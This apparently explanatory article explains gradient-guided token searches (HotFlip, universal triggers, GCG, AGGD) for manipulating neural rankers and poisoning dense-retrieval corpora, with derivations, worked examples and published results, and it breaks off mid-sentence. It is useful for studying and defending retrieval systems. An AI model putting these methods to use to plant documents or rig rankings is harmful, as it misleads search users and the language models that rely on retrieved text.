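# Gradient-guided token search for universal ranking triggers

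## What is a universal ranking trigger?

A universal ranking trigger is a short sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that moves a document up or down a search engine's results for many different queries. It usually reads as nonsense. A program finds it by testing tokens on a neural ranker, the machine-learning model that orders the results, and uses the ranker's gradients to narrow down which tokens to try. Adding the sequence to a document, most often at the beginning, changes the document's rank even though its subject stays the same.

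Triggers are one kind of adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. Most adversarial examples work for a single input, but a universal trigger has to work for inputs that weren't used to choose it. This makes it harder to find and more informative about the model.

### Three kinds of ranker

Search systems usually work in two stages, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024). The first stage retrieves a small number of documents from a collection that may hold millions. The second stage, reranking, puts those documents in their final order. Many of the experiments use MS MARCO, a public collection of real Bing queries and 8.8 million passages. In a typical experiment, an older keyword-matching formula called BM25 picks the top 100 or 1,000 passages for a query, and the neural model reranks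 only those.

A cross-encoder reads the query and one document together and returns a relevance score. Many cross-encoders build on the language model BERT. They need a full run of the network for every pair of query and document, so they normally rerank documents that a faster system has already retrieved. Because a cross-encoder scores each document separately, a trigger changes only the score of the document that contains it.

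A dense retriever turns the query and the document into separate vectors, that is, lists of numbers, and scores the pair by how similar the vectors are. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, write this as

$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_q(q)^{\top} E_p(p),$$

where $E_q$ and $E_p$ are the networks that encode queries and passages. The system can compute all the document vectors in advance and then look up the nearest ones, which is fast enough for the first stage. It also means that a document has the same vector whatever the user asks. To rank high for many queries, that one vector must lie close to many query vectors.

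The newest kind, the listwise LLM reranker, is a language model that reads the query and all the retrieved documents in one prompt and writes out an ordering. When the list is too long for one prompt, the model processes it in overlapping groups. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) ran RankZephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20 documents at a time, shifting by 10 documents at each step. A document's position depends on the other documents in the prompt, and there is no separate relevance score for a search to optimize.

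### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so a five-token trigger has more than 10²² possible forms, far too many to test one by one.

Gradients offer a way around this. A model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector that represents the token inside the network (768 numbers in the standard BERT). The rest of the computation is differentiable, so the relevance score has a gradient with respect to each embedding. This gradient is a list of 768 slopes, each giving the rate at which the score changes as one number in the embedding changes. A single backward pass through the network computes the slopes for every position in the text.

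The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, but replacing a token means jumping from one embedding to another, with no usable token in between. Search programs therefore use the gradient to estimate how much each replacement would change the score. This estimate is called the HotFlip score. The programs keep the most promising replacements and run the model on them to measure the actual change.

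Computing a gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. An attacker with black-box access, who can only send queries and see the results, often trains a stand-in model on the target's rankings and runs the search on that, as Liu, Kang and colleagues did in *Order-Disorder* (2022). How well the trigger works on the target then depends on how closely the two models agree.

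### One query or all of them

The document that carries the trigger is the target document. Promotion means raising it in the results and demotion means lowering it. A per-query trigger serves one query and one document, and a universal trigger has to serve many of both. Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, call these local and global attacks, and their notation shows the difference clearly. Let $\Phi(q,d)$ be the score that the ranker gives document $d$ for query $q$, and let $d \odot x$ be the document with trigger $x$ added. A per-query demotion trigger solves

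$$\arg\min_{x} \; \Phi(q,\, d \odot x).$$

The universal version puts an average in front:

$$\arg\min_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{(q,d)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\Phi(q,\, d \odot x)\big].$$

The expectation is the average score with the trigger added, taken over pairs of a query and one of its documents drawn from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The best trigger is the one with the lowest average, or the highest when the goal is promotion. In practice, the expectation is a mean over a finite sample of queries and documents.

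A trigger can have a high average even if it works very well on half the queries and has no effect on the rest. The formula also uses scores, while the attacker cares about ranks, and raising the score of a document already in first place gains nothing. A trigger that works on all the queries used in the search may still fail on new ones, so Zhong and colleagues apply a stricter test with queries that were not used in the search.

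Their work is on adversarial passages, which are closely related to triggers. The whole passage is built token by token so that a dense retriever returns it for many queries. The attacker adds it to the collection as a new document and leaves the existing documents unchanged.

### Why copying the query is not enough

A much simpler way to promote a page for a known query is to paste the query into the page. Liu, Kang and colleagues tested this on 100 queries, using the five lowest-ranked passages from a list of 1,000 for each. Adding the query text to the front moved 84.4% of those passages into the top 20 of one BERT-based ranker. Their gradient search, which built a separate six-word trigger for each query and passage, moved 6.6% into the top 20, or 10.6% when the triggers didn't have to be fluent and on topic.

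Inserting a single word can raise a document's rank. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) averaged the word vectors of a query, took the word nearest to that average, and inserted it once into the target document. When they used gradients to help choose the position, 91% of documents rose in a BERT reranker's list of 100, by about 13 places on average, compared with 57% when they put the same word at the start of the document.

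Query insertion is easy for spam filters to detect. In the *Order-Disorder* experiments, an automatic spam detector at one setting flagged 80% of the passages with pasted queries and 14% of those with the fluent per-query triggers.

A more basic limit of pasting the query into a page is that the inserted text has to change with every query. The words of a question about chair yoga don't raise a page's score when the next user asks about tax returns. Pasting in a thousand queries would cover a thousand searches, but the inserted text would no longer be short. A universal trigger has to raise the score when the query isn't known in advance, so it cannot rely on matching the query's words.

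*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) gives some idea of how much harder that is, though it tested a neighbouring task, in which language models label documents as relevant or not. It compared passages stuffed with the query or its words against passages that opened with a fixed sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer. The fixed sentence, in effect a handwritten universal trigger, misled the models less than the stuffing did.

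When Wang and colleagues let their search choose tokens for one query at a time, about half of the promoting tokens were words from the query. A good part of what such a search finds is therefore a way to insert the query, so success rates for per-query promotion are weak evidence about universal triggers.

### Where the method came from

The technique began with text classifiers. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a character-level model that sorted news articles by topic. It used one forward and one backward pass to estimate which single character swap would most increase the model's loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. It then combined several swaps and made the model misclassify more than 90% of the articles. Each set of swaps was chosen for a single article.

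Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, asked whether one sequence could work on any input. They attached the same trigger to every example in a batch and updated it using the gradient averaged over the batch. Adding three words to the front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Only the loss function depended on the task, so other researchers could apply the algorithm to any model with a differentiable loss.

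Wang and colleagues applied this method to ranking by replacing the classification loss with a BERT cross-encoder's relevance score. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), a survey that shares three authors with Wang and colleagues' paper, reports that the resulting five-token universal triggers moved documents up by 63 places or down by 84 on average. Zhong and colleagues followed a year later with work on dense retrievers.

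### Who looks for triggers, and why

The obvious motive is to manipulate search results. Wang and colleagues point out that search engine optimisation companies would profit from terms that lift any document, and Zhong and colleagues see a danger for sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, where anyone can add text. Universality makes the threat worse because, as Wallace and colleagues note, people with no access to the model and no technical skill can copy a trigger once it exists. Finding one, however, requires the model's weights or a good imitation of them, and usually a sample of real queries, which Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas call a strong assumption in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025). All the experiments described here come from researchers working on public models and datasets.

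Developers can run the same search before releasing a ranker to find where it fails and fix it. They can also train the ranker on what the search finds. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added HotFlip examples to their classifier's training data, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 69%, which is an improvement but still a poor defence. Li and colleagues suggest a similar approach for dense retrievers, using adversarial passages as examples of what not to return.

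A third use is diagnosis. If a handful of tokens changes the score for hundreds of unrelated queries, the ranker is relying on a signal of relevance, or of irrelevance, that has nothing to do with the query. A universal trigger therefore reveals more about the model's general behavior than an adversarial example for one query, which might reflect an oddity of that query or document. Anand and colleagues list universal triggers among the methods for explaining rankers, but the explanation is only partial. Wang and colleagues found that their recurring tokens were neither common in the collection nor correlated with the relevance labels, and left the cause open.

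### How to measure a change in rank

Papers in this area report several measures, and a trigger can look strong on one and weak on another.

The average rank shift is the mean number of places the target documents move. It depends heavily on the length of the list, because a document cannot move 700 places in a list of 100.

The normalised rank shift corrects for this. Wang and colleagues divide each shift by the largest one possible, so a document that falls from rank 10 to rank 55 in a list of 100 has fallen 45 of a possible 90 places, or 50%. The survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues divides by the starting rank instead. The two versions give nearly the same result for promotion, with a rise from 80 to 20 coming to 76% on the first and 75% on the second. The second version doesn't make sense for demotion, because the fall from 10 to 55 would come out as −450%.

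The share of documents reaching the top $k$ counts how many targets end up among the first 10, 20 or 50 results.

Zhong and colleagues evaluate adversarial passages using the top-$k$ attack success rate, which is the share of test queries for which at least one planted passage appears in the first $k$ results. Planting more passages can raise this rate even if each one works for only a few queries.

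"Attack success rate" without the "top-$k$" has no fixed meaning. Bigdeli and colleagues counted any rise in rank as a success, while Wallace and colleagues, in their question-answering tests, required the model to give the exact answer they had chosen.

Which trigger is better can depend on the measure used. Suppose two triggers are tested on the same four documents, which start at ranks 90, 80, 70 and 60 in a list of 100. Trigger A moves them to ranks 30, 25, 20 and 15. Trigger B moves the first to rank 5 and the last to rank 8, and leaves the other two at 80 and 70.

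| Measure | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that rise at all | 100% | 50% |
| Average rank shift | 52.5 places | 34.3 places |
| Normalised rank shift (share of the possible rise) | 71% | 46% |
| Documents reaching the top 10 | 0% | 50% |

Trigger A wins on three of the four measures, yet it never gets a document onto the first page of ten results.

The same thing happens in published data. Bigdeli and colleagues inserted sentences that a language model had written for each query, and kept the best one for each document. Documents from the bottom of a list of 1,000 rose 781 places on average, and 29.1% of them reached the top 10. Documents that started between ranks 51 and 100 rose only 59 places on average, but 62.2% reached the top 10. In *Order-Disorder*, per-query triggers from a plain HotFlip search raised 68.8% of passages but put none in the top 20. The average rise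 across all passages was 173 places.

The right measure depends on the purpose of the search. The share reaching the top $k$ comes closest to what a manipulator wants, because users look mostly at the first few results. For a researcher studying what the model has learned, a shift from rank 900 to rank 300 is just as interesting, even if no user would see it.

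## How does a gradient choose which token to try?

The search improves a trigger one token at a time, at each step replacing a token with one that lowers the loss. For a demotion trigger, the loss can be the ranker's relevance score. For promotion, it is the same score with the sign reversed. A short calculation gives the HotFlip score, which estimates how each possible replacement would change the loss.

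### Deriving the HotFlip score

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token now at position $i$ of the trigger, and $e'$ the embedding of a possible replacement. With the rest of the text fixed, the loss $L$ is a smooth function of the embedding at that position. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function with its tangent plane at $e_i$:

$$L(e') \approx L(e_i) + (e' - e_i)^{\top}\nabla_{e_i} L.$$

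Moving $L(e_i)$ to the other side gives the estimated change in loss, which is the HotFlip score:

$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e_i)^{\top}\nabla_{e_i} L.$$

To score a swap, the program subtracts the old embedding from the new one, multiplies each of the 768 differences by the matching slope, and adds the products. A large negative score means the swap should lower the loss a lot. The score leaves out the curvature of the loss, so its error grows roughly with the square of the distance between the two embeddings.

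The score is $e'^{\top}\nabla_{e_i} L$ minus $e_i^{\top}\nabla_{e_i} L$. The second term is the same for every replacement at a given position, so a program that fills one position at a time can rank tokens by the first term alone. *CamoDocs* (2026), a paper on planting documents for language models to retrieve, does this. A program that compares swaps at different positions needs both terms.

The original derivation by Ebrahimi and colleagues is equivalent but represents each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at that character's place in the alphabet and zeros everywhere else. Swapping *a* for *b* moves the 1 from *a* to *b*, so the estimated change is the slope at *b* minus the slope at *a*. Looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying a one-hot vector by the table of embeddings, so the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector contains $e'^{\top}\nabla_{e_i} L$ for every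 token in the vocabulary.

The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} L$ doesn't depend on the replacement token, so after one forward and one backward pass, scoring each candidate takes only one dot product. For the standard BERT, that is about 23 million multiplications per position (30,522 tokens times 768 numbers). Wallace and colleagues report that scoring the whole vocabulary this way took less computation than a single forward pass in every model they attacked. Computing the exact loss for every single-token swap in a five-token trigger would take more than 150,000 forward passes for one query and one document.

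The gradient of an average loss is the average of the individual gradients, so for a universal trigger the program can average the gradients across the batch and then score the vocabulary once. A larger batch requires more forward and backward passes but no more dot products.

### A toy case

A two-dimensional example shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and that the loss is

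$$L(x,y) = -x + 0.5y + 0.4x^2.$$

The current token sits at $(0,0)$, where the loss is 0 and the gradient is $(-1,\ 0.5)$. There are three possible replacements.

| Token | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| B | (1, −1) | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| C | (0, 1) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Token A has the best estimate, but B lowers the loss almost three times as much. The estimate leaves out the term $0.4x^2$, which adds 1.6 to the loss at A and only 0.4 at B. For C the estimate is exact, because the loss is linear in $y$. A token farther out in the same direction as A, at $(4,0)$, would have an even better estimate, −4, but would raise the loss by 2.4.

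A program that always took the token with the best estimate would choose A. If it kept the best two and ran the model on both, it would find B, which takes two forward passes. Trigger searches therefore use the gradient only to pick candidates, then choose among them by exact loss. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), another paper on planted documents, calls the mismatch between estimated and true loss an approximation gap, and its search also computes every candidate's exact loss before choosing.

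### How good is the shortlist?

In a real model, the gap between the estimated and actual change in loss can be very large. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) used the same estimate to pick word substitutions that would stop a classifier from learning from a text. It compared estimated and actual changes on a sentiment classifier and found that the estimates had the right sign but were far too small. In an untrained model, the estimated drop in loss was 0.0004 and the actual drop was 0.0098. In a trained model, the estimated drop was 0.0012 and the actual drop was 0.37, about 300 times larger. In another case, the estimate was about 11 times too small.

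A shortlist depends only on the order of the tokens, so getting the size wrong would do no harm if the order were right. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, compared each token's rank under the estimate with its true rank. The token ranked first by the estimate was the best swap 9% of the time, and the best swap was among the estimate's top ten 58% of the time.

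The second figure is far above chance, since ten tokens drawn at random from BERT's vocabulary would include the best swap only about once in 3,000 tries. A shortlist of ten still misses the best swap in two cases out of five, and most programs test more than ten. Su and colleagues tested 150 candidates per step in their main experiments. The search can also succeed without finding the best swap at each step, because it only needs some swap that lowers the loss and can return to the same position later.

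Gradient estimates look less reliable in interpretability research, where people search for text that strongly activates a particular feature inside a language model. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, replayed recorded searches on Gemma 2 2B, an open model with two billion parameters. At each step they drew 64 new swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and noted which ones were real improvements. A token near the top of the 1,024 was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top.

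They also drew 64 swaps from the model's own next-word predictions, without using the gradient. Many of the improvements found this way had poor gradient scores, and those with the worst scores were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The shortlist may well work better on rankers, because many words can move a relevance score, while a feature that responds to one specific word is a harder target. Still, the result suggests taking a fairly long shortlist and sampling from it, rather than testing only the top few.

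Another remedy is to improve the gradient estimate. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, make 50 copies of the current trigger, change one random token in each, and average the 50 gradients. Averaging tends to cancel slopes that exist only at the current combination of tokens and keep those that hold across its neighbours. Their attack, which aims to get a passage into a dense retriever's top results for target queries, adds this averaging and two other changes to the basic method. Removing any one of the three reduced the attack's success by 5–16%.

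### Searching for several tokens at once

The score estimates the effect of swapping one token, but a trigger has several tokens whose effects interact, so the best second token may depend on the first.

The original HotFlip search dealt with this by making one flip, running the model forward and backward again, and estimating the next flip from the new gradient. It added up the estimates and used beam search, which keeps several partial sequences instead of only the best one. Keeping *b* sequences through *r* flips takes on the order of *br* forward and backward passes. Testing every flip exactly would multiply that by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

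Wallace and colleagues kept the beam but ranked the sequences by their exact loss. Their procedure starts from a filler trigger, such as a common word repeated, and then runs as follows.

1. Attach the trigger to every example in a batch, run the model forward and backward, and average the gradient at each trigger position.
2. For each position, compute the HotFlip score of every token in the vocabulary and keep the best *k*.
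3. At the leftmost position, try each of the *k* candidates, measure the exact loss on the batch, and keep the *b* best sequences.
4. At the next position, try the *k* candidates for that position in each of the *b* sequences. Measure the exact loss of all *b* × *k* results and again keep the best *b*.
5. Continue to the last position. The best sequence becomes the new trigger.
6. Return to step 1 with another batch, and stop when the loss no longer improves.

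With five tokens, *k* = 20 and *b* = 5, one sweep tests 20 sequences at the first position and 100 at each of the other four, for a total of 420. The shortlists for all five positions come from a single gradient, computed before any token has changed. That gradient is out of date by the fifth position, which is another reason to make the final choice by exact loss.

Wallace and colleagues kept both settings small because they had few GPUs, and they expected larger values to give better triggers.

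| Task | Candidates per position (*k*) | Beam width (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, word triggers | 20 | 1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, character triggers | 20 | 3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 40 | 1 |
| Answering questions about a paragraph | 20 | 5 |
| Text generation with GPT-2 | 100 | 1 |

A beam width of 1 is an ordinary greedy search, which keeps only the best sequence at each position. A test with five-word triggers on a sentiment classifier held the width at 1 and varied *k*. More candidates made the triggers much more effective, as one would expect if the best swap is often well down the list.

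A wider beam helped substantially in reading comprehension (answering questions about a paragraph) but brought little or no improvement in classification. A likely reason is that the tokens in a sentiment trigger can each push the model towards the same label more or less independently. A reading comprehension trigger contains a fixed false answer, and the tokens around it have to make that answer look right. Their order can matter a great deal. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled these tokens, the success rate of their trigger for "why" questions (the share for which the model gave exactly the planted answer) fell from 31.6% to 1.7% on average. For "who" questions, it fell only from 34.4% to 27.8%.

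Beam search can help when attacking classifiers. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that it beat greedy search on news articles, especially when they required the classifier to be confident in its wrong answer. But they were changing up to 10% of the characters in a single article, so they had many more choices to combine than in a three-word trigger.

When the procedure stops, we know only that no swap on the current shortlists helps. A trigger that differs in two or three tokens may still be better. How much this matters seems to vary. Wallace and colleagues repeated their search from several random starting points and reached similar losses each time, which suggests that many different triggers work about equally well. Cardoso and colleagues got less consistent results with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a related search that samples its swaps at random. Runs from the same starting text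 typically reached activations that differed by up to 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text.

### The same search on a relevance score

When Wang and colleagues put the relevance score $\Phi(q, d \odot x)$ in place of the classifier's loss, the best replacement for trigger token $x_i$ in a demotion attack became approximately

$$\arg\min_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \; [v - x_i]^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_i} \Phi(q,\, d \odot x),$$

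where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $v$ and $x_i$ stand for embeddings. The trigger starts as a row of BERT's mask tokens, the blanks that the model learned to fill in during its original training. A beam search then picks the combination, and the program repeats the process until the score stops falling.

The search for a universal trigger used the same scoring formula, but updated the tokens on all the queries and stopped when the average relevance score no longer fell. The gradient is taken only with respect to the trigger's embeddings, so the queries and the rest of each document don't change.

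Averaging over hundreds of queries makes the search less likely to choose the query words that were common in the per-query promotion triggers. A word that helps with only one query adds almost nothing to the average, so a token with a modest effect on nearly every query will outrank it.

The same approach applies to dense retrievers, with the similarity between query and passage replacing the relevance score. Each step of Zhong and colleagues' search, which Li and colleagues reproduced, picks one random position in the adversarial passage, shortlists tokens by the average gradient over a set of queries, and keeps the best one according to the exact similarity. GCG and AGGD, which Su and colleagues propose, differ mainly in how they distribute candidates across positions.

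### Moving through continuous space

An alternative is to adjust the embeddings freely by gradient descent and then convert the result back into tokens. In practice, the conversion is the hardest part.

At each step, projected gradient descent moves the token's embedding a small distance against the gradient, to $e_i - \alpha\nabla_{e_i} L$, and then rounds to the nearest real token. Wallace and colleagues found that this converged more slowly than searching with the HotFlip score, which they used in all their experiments.

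A little algebra suggests why. The token nearest to the new point is the one that minimises

$$(e' - e_i)^{\top}\nabla_{e_i} L + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert e' - e_i\rVert^2,$$

which is the HotFlip score plus a penalty for distance. With a small step size $\alpha$ the penalty dominates, the nearest token is the one already there, and nothing changes. With a very large step the penalty fades and the method picks the same token as the HotFlip score. In the toy case, a step size of 0.5 leaves the current token in place, a step size of 1 selects B, and a step size of 3 selects A. So the method can find the right token when the HotFlip score alone would not, but only for step sizes between about 0.67 and 2. Nobody knows the right range in advance, and it may differ from one position to the next.

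*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) delays the rounding and does it more carefully. It replaces the token at each position with a soft word, a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. The weights are continuous, so ordinary gradient steps can improve them (the experiments used 30 steps per round). A beam search then goes from left to right, takes the words with the largest weights at each position, and tests each one in the model while the later positions are still mixtures. If there is room for improvement, the resulting words become the starting point for another round. Taking only the word with the largest weight at every position gave worse results, because it ignores how neighbouring words interact.

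The test of the soft-word method used 50 search topics and Birch, a ranker that uses BERT to score the sentences of news articles. For each topic, a 30-token sequence made without the query's own words was inserted into irrelevant articles ranked 900 to 1,000. This moved 49.9% of the articles into the top ten and 86.7% into the top 100. A HotFlip search moved none into the top ten and 16.5% into the top 100.

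Not all of this large gap is due to the soft words. The HotFlip search in this comparison was a simple greedy one without a beam, so the experiment changed two things at once. The gap was also smaller on other tasks. When the model had to choose the next line of a conversation from 20 options, one version picked the HotFlip text 78.5% of the time and the soft-word text 99.8% of the time. All the sequences were made for a single query or input, so it's unclear how well soft words would work for a universal trigger.

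A newer method, from *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Lupart and colleagues, 2025), skips the word-by-word search. It first trains a network to reconstruct a document's tokens from the embeddings that a dense retriever computes for them. For each target document, it then trains a small second network to shift those embeddings so that they stay close to the originals but the first network decodes them into different words. The result is a nonsensical text that the retriever places near the original document. The method needs no queries, but each text is made for one document.

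It took about two minutes per document, roughly a quarter of the time a fast HotFlip implementation needed, not counting the time to train the reconstruction network. The paper describes the two methods as equally effective, which is fair for the top 50 results, but HotFlip did better at reaching the top ten on all six datasets. On Natural Questions, a set of real questions with answers in Wikipedia, the HotFlip text reached the top ten for 77% of queries, compared with 49% for the reconstructed text.

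### Turning tokens back into text

All these searches edit lists of tokens, but anyone who wants to change a search result has to publish text, which the ranker may split into different tokens. For example, a search might choose the token *play* followed by the word-ending *-ing*. Written out, they form *playing*, which is a single token in BERT's vocabulary. The ranker then receives one token instead of two, with a different embedding, and every later token shifts by one position.

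Wallace and colleagues dealt with this problem in their attack on GPT-2 by converting the trigger to text after each replacement and tokenizing it again. With triggers of three to six tokens, the problem rarely affected the search.

Longer triggers have more places where converting the tokens to text and back can produce different tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif, who worked with 100-token triggers, discard any candidate that changes in this way. They blame this mismatch for much of the poor performance of the earlier method by Zhong and colleagues on real text. In one test, each method had to get a passage into the top ten for a single known query. On the retriever GTR-T5, the earlier method succeeded for 27% of queries, while filling the same space with copies of the query succeeded for 57%. Ben-Tov and Sharif's method succeeded for every query on all nine retrievers. Feeding the optimised tokens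 straight into the model would hide the mismatch and make an attack look stronger than it is.

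## How do greedy coordinate gradient and related searches differ?

One backward pass gives a HotFlip score to every token at every position, but each exact test of a swap requires another run of the model. Searches therefore differ mainly in which swaps they test. With a 30-token trigger and 150 tests per step, a search can test 150 tokens at one position, five tokens at every position, or a random mixture.

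### Three ways to spend the same tests

In the procedures below, the trigger has *m* tokens and the program makes *n* exact tests per step. Zhong and colleagues attacked dense retrievers with random-position HotFlip:

1. Pick one of the *m* positions at random.
2. Rank the vocabulary at that position by HotFlip score and keep the best *n* tokens.
3. Try each of them in the trigger and measure the exact loss.
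4. If the best one lowers the loss, keep it. Otherwise leave the trigger as it was.
5. Return to step 1, and stop after a fixed number of steps.

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in 2023 to optimise prompts for language models. At each step, it considers token swaps at every position.

1. At every position, keep the *k* tokens with the best HotFlip scores. This gives a pool of *m* × *k* possible swaps.
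2. Draw *n* swaps from the pool at random.
3. Apply each swap to its own copy of the trigger and measure the exact loss.
4. Make the best copy the new trigger.
5. Compute a new gradient and return to step 1.

Approximate greedy gradient descent (AGGD), from Su and colleagues, also covers all the positions but leaves nothing to chance:

1. At every position, take the *n*/*m* tokens with the best HotFlip scores, which makes *n* swaps in total.
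2. Measure the exact loss of all *n*.
3. If the best swap lowers the loss, adopt it, compute a new gradient and return to step 1.
4. If no swap lowers the loss, move down to the next *n*/*m* tokens at every position and test those. Keep moving down until something helps.

The table below compares the three searches for a 30-token trigger with 150 tests per step. The GCG row assumes *k* = 256, the value Ben-Tov and Sharif used when they ran GCG on a retriever.

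| Search | Positions tested | Tokens tested at each | Where they stand in the gradient's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-position HotFlip | 1 | 150 | 1st to 150th |
| GCG | nearly all 30 | 5 on average | anywhere from 1st to 256th |
| AGGD | all 30 | 5 | 1st to 5th, then 6th to 10th, and so on |

GCG and AGGD test about the same number of tokens per position and differ only in how far down the gradient's ranking they go. AGGD should do better when the gradient ranks the top few tokens accurately. GCG should do better when the gradient separates promising tokens from unpromising ones but does little more, which is roughly what Cardoso and colleagues found inside a language model. Random-position HotFlip is harder to justify in either case, because it tests the 150th-ranked token at one position before the top-ranked token at the other 29.

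A program can also use the gradient to choose the positions. To place their single word, Karmakar and colleagues measure the length of the gradient vector at each token of the document, then test an insertion at each of the positions where it is longest. A long gradient means that the loss is sensitive at that position, but there may be no real token in the direction that would help, so the exact tests are still necessary.

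### A two-token example

Su and colleagues use a two-token sequence to show how random-position HotFlip gets stuck. To add numbers to their example, suppose each step allows four exact tests, no swap at position 1 lowers the loss, and exactly one swap at position 2 does. GCG keeps the eight tokens with the best gradient rank at each position and tests four different swaps from these 16. The number of tests needed to find the useful token depends on its gradient rank.

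| Rank of the useful token | Random-position HotFlip | GCG | AGGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 on average | 16 on average | 4 |
| 3rd | 8 on average | 16 on average | 8 |
| 5th | never finds it | 16 on average | 12 |
| 9th | never finds it | never finds it | 20 |

Half the time, random-position HotFlip picks position 1, tests four useless tokens and leaves the trigger unchanged. The gradient and the shortlists then stay the same too, so at the next step it again has an even chance of repeating the same four tests. In a quarter of runs, it wastes at least two steps this way.

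Longer triggers make this worse. If only one position in 30 has a useful token on its shortlist, the program picks a wrong position 29 times on average before it picks the right one. At 150 tests per step, it runs an average of 4,350 tests without finding a useful token.

When the useful token ranks fifth, it isn't on the shortlist, so the program repeats the same eight swaps until it runs out of steps. A record of failed positions would prevent the repeats, but it wouldn't add the fifth-ranked token to the shortlist. AGGD avoids both problems because it tests each swap only once between changes and always has another tier to try.

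GCG performs poorly in this example because only one swap is useful. When many swaps would help, a random sample is likely to include several of them.

### AGGD and HotFlip on five retrievers

Su and colleagues compared AGGD with random-position HotFlip on five dense retrievers. Each search built a single 30-token adversarial passage over 2,000 steps, with 150 candidates per step. A third search used no gradient and drew its 150 candidates from the vocabulary at random. The team ran everything four times. The passages are universal in the sense used here because they were optimised on training queries and tested on unseen ones. The table gives the percentage of test queries for which the passage reached the top 20.

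| Retriever | Natural Questions: AGGD | HotFlip | Random | MS MARCO: AGGD | HotFlip | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 92.5 | 91.1 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 66.9 |
| Contriever-MS | 63.5 | 58.4 | 32.5 | 24.4 | 22.7 | 14.0 |
| ANCE | 80.9 | 65.7 | 31.0 | 93.6 | 76.2 | 49.4 |
| DPR (four datasets) | 6.9 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| DPR (Natural Questions only) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

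Contriever was trained on text without labelled queries, and Contriever-MS is the same model further trained on MS MARCO. DPR and ANCE were both trained on questions paired with relevant passages, but ANCE's training repeatedly added irrelevant passages that the model could not easily distinguish from relevant ones.

AGGD has a clear advantage over HotFlip only on ANCE, where it leads by 15 points on Natural Questions (80.92% against 65.68%) and 17 on MS MARCO (93.6% against 76.16%). The four runs varied much less than that, except for HotFlip on MS MARCO, which had a standard deviation of 9 points. AGGD's passage ranked first for 16.4% of Natural Questions queries and HotFlip's for 8.7%, a larger relative gap. On Contriever and DPR, the differences between the searches are about as large as the variation between runs. For Contriever-MS on MS MARCO, that variation reached 17 points for AGGD,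 while the two searches differed by two points.

The random column gives results for trial and error without any gradient, which reached the top 20 for 80% of Natural Questions queries on Contriever. A high success rate on that model is therefore little evidence that a search is good. The gradient does greatly reduce the number of candidates to test. In a separate experiment on Natural Questions, random replacement needed 900 candidates per step to match HotFlip with 30.

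These percentages come from samples of 10,000 passages, which Su and colleagues drew from each dataset to make the datasets comparable. Natural Questions has about 2.7 million passages, so a passage ranked 20th in its sample would rank somewhere around 5,400th in the full collection. When Li and colleagues tested single HotFlip passages against ANCE on all 2.7 million, the passages reached the top 20 for only 1–2% of queries, even though they were longer and the search ran for more steps. AGGD's lead on ANCE is good evidence that it optimises better, but it is unknown how much of that lead would remain in a full-size collection.

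Su and colleagues also compared the shortlists directly. They had each method propose 150 swaps for each of 400 passages, then measured every swap on validation queries from Natural Questions. With Contriever as the retriever, AGGD's list contained the best swap proposed by any of the three methods more than 85% of the time, while HotFlip's contained it less than 13% of the time. With ANCE and Contriever-MS, AGGD's list contained it more than 92% of the time.

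Yet Contriever is the model on which AGGD and HotFlip had almost equal final results. AGGD's shortlist was much better at each step, but its final passage was only slightly better, if at all. Over 2,000 steps, HotFlip apparently found enough smaller improvements to nearly match it. The results were also close when AGGD replaced HotFlip in an attack that writes texts for one question at a time, to make a language model give a chosen wrong answer. Across seven language models and two datasets, the success rates differed by at most five percentage points.

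### Making GCG universal

To find a universal trigger, GCG sums the gradients over a batch of queries before it scores the vocabulary, as the earlier trigger searches do. It then chooses the sampled swap with the smallest total loss over the batch. A swap that lowers the loss by 3 on one query but raises it by 1 on each of four others increases the total by 1, so GCG ranks it below any swap that lowers the total. AGGD and random-position HotFlip find universal triggers in the same way.

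On a cross-encoder, every exact test requires a run of the model for every query in the batch. With 150 tests and 100 queries, that is 15,000 runs per step. A dense retriever offers a shortcut. For a batch of queries $B$ and a passage $a$,

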